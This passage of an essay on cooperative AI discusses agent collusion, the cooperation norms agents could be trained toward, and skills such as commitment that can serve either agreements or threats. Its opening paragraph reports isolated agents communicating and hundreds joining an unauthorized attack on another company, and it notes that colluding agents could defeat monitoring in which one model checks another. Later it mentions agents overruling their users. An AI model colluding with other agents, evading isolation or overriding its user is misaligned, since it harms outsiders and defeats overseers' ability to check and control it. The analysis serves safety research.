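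Agents may also cooperate against the people who are supposed to control them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorized attack on another company. Some safety methods, such as having one model check another's work, depend on agents not cooperating. A model trained to cooperate with every newcomer might also cooperate with the model it is supposed to be checking.

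Concern for outsiders addresses this danger, but it is the hardest of the three targets to specify. Cleanup and Harvest contain nobody outside the game, so agents trained there get no practice at it. In real markets, the agent may not observe the customers at all. A ban on harming outsiders would also be too broad, because it would stop a seller from cutting its price, which hurts competitors but helps customers. An agent that weighed everyone's welfare for itself might overrule its user because of a poor guess, or give in to a newcomer that lied about someone being harmed.

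A more modest target is for agents to follow society's existing rules about which kinds of cooperation are acceptable. Dafoe and colleagues mention bans on price-fixing and on students sharing answers in exams. Following these rules requires less independent judgement, but Hammond and colleagues warn that current law may not cover collusion between AI systems, particularly where it is hard to say that a system intended anything. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks* adds that there is no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion. For example, the petrol stations' payoffs are the same as those in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent has to know about the customers to tell the two cases apart.

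### Which properties lead to good outcomes?

The Cooperative AI Foundation has proposed studying agents' properties one at a time before deciding which to encourage. It argues that agents' behavior in simple dilemmas is poor evidence of how they would behave in real situations, partly because language models respond strongly to how a game is described, even when the payoffs stay the same. It wants researchers to find out how each property affects interactions between agents, and to measure how much of it a given agent has.

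In GovSim, a 2024 test, language models share fish, pasture or a limit on pollution. According to Hammond and colleagues, the best of 15 models kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that groups managed their resources more sustainably when the agents considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. This finding is more useful to a designer than an overall cooperation score because it links a specific habit of reasoning to a better result.

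The foundation's list includes several properties that the three broad targets do not distinguish. *Impartiality* concerns whether an agent treats some partners better than others for irrelevant reasons, as the contest entries with secret handshakes did. *Positional preferences* include wanting to finish ahead of others. *Baseline assumptions* are what an agent assumes about a stranger, which affects whether it interprets an unfamiliar convention as hostility. An agent could defend itself well and still do nothing when a neighbour is cheated, and the list covers these behaviours separately, as *exploitability* and *third-party sanctioning*.

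The foundation doesn't say which of these properties are desirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where it is used. For example, a willingness to punish can support a fair norm or enforce a cartel. This caution is sensible, but it means developers can't yet use the list to decide what to train. The foundation acknowledges that leaving out or misdefining a key property could undermine the analysis. It would still use whole-game simulations to check whether agents with a known set of properties produce the predicted outcome.

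### Skills that also serve threats

Agents with better dispositions still need skill, but some cooperative skills are dangerous in an agent with the wrong disposition. Understanding other agents makes it easier to deceive them, and an agent that can commit to a peaceful agreement can also commit to a threat. In a seminar for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the field should concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare. They called this differential progress on cooperative intelligence.

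Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver will make room only if the car can promise to keep moving and not settle in that driver's lane. Both benefit if the promise is believable. Now suppose two agents must agree on how to divide ten coins or get nothing, and one of them can bind itself to reject any offer below nine. The other then does best by accepting one coin. If both agents bind themselves this way before talking, neither gets anything.

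Developers therefore need separate targets for what an agent can do and what it tends to do. A disposition against making threats would solve the problem in the coin example while still allowing the promise in the road example. But a developer controls only the dispositions of its own agents, and once it publishes a method for making commitments believable, others can build that method into agents that make threats.

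The essay *Cooperative AI* accepts that the skills needed for cooperation can also be used for manipulation and extortion, but argues that these skills will emerge anyway because people outside the field are already developing them. On this view, cooperation researchers should study the skills as they emerge and look for ways to favour the beneficial uses.

Dafoe and colleagues are more optimistic. Their working hypothesis is that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to leave people better off overall. They argue that cooperation benefits the cooperators directly, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. They also argue that equal gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, much as two chess players who improve equally keep roughly the same chances against each other. They add that larger cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than small parasitic ones.

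Much depends on whether the skills are widely shared. In the petrol example, the side effect is larger than the direct benefit. Customers would be in a stronger position if they also had capable agents that could compare prices and organise a switch to another seller. If only the stations have such agents, making those agents more skilled makes the cartel more stable. Coercive skills also don't cancel out when one side improves faster than the other.

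Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring tools that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion. Commitments that need everyone's agreement, such as contracts, may be safer than commitments that one agent can make alone. Requiring everyone's agreement would rule out the unilateral demand for nine coins, but it wouldn't protect the petrol stations' customers, because a price-fixing agreement is also a contract that all its parties accept.
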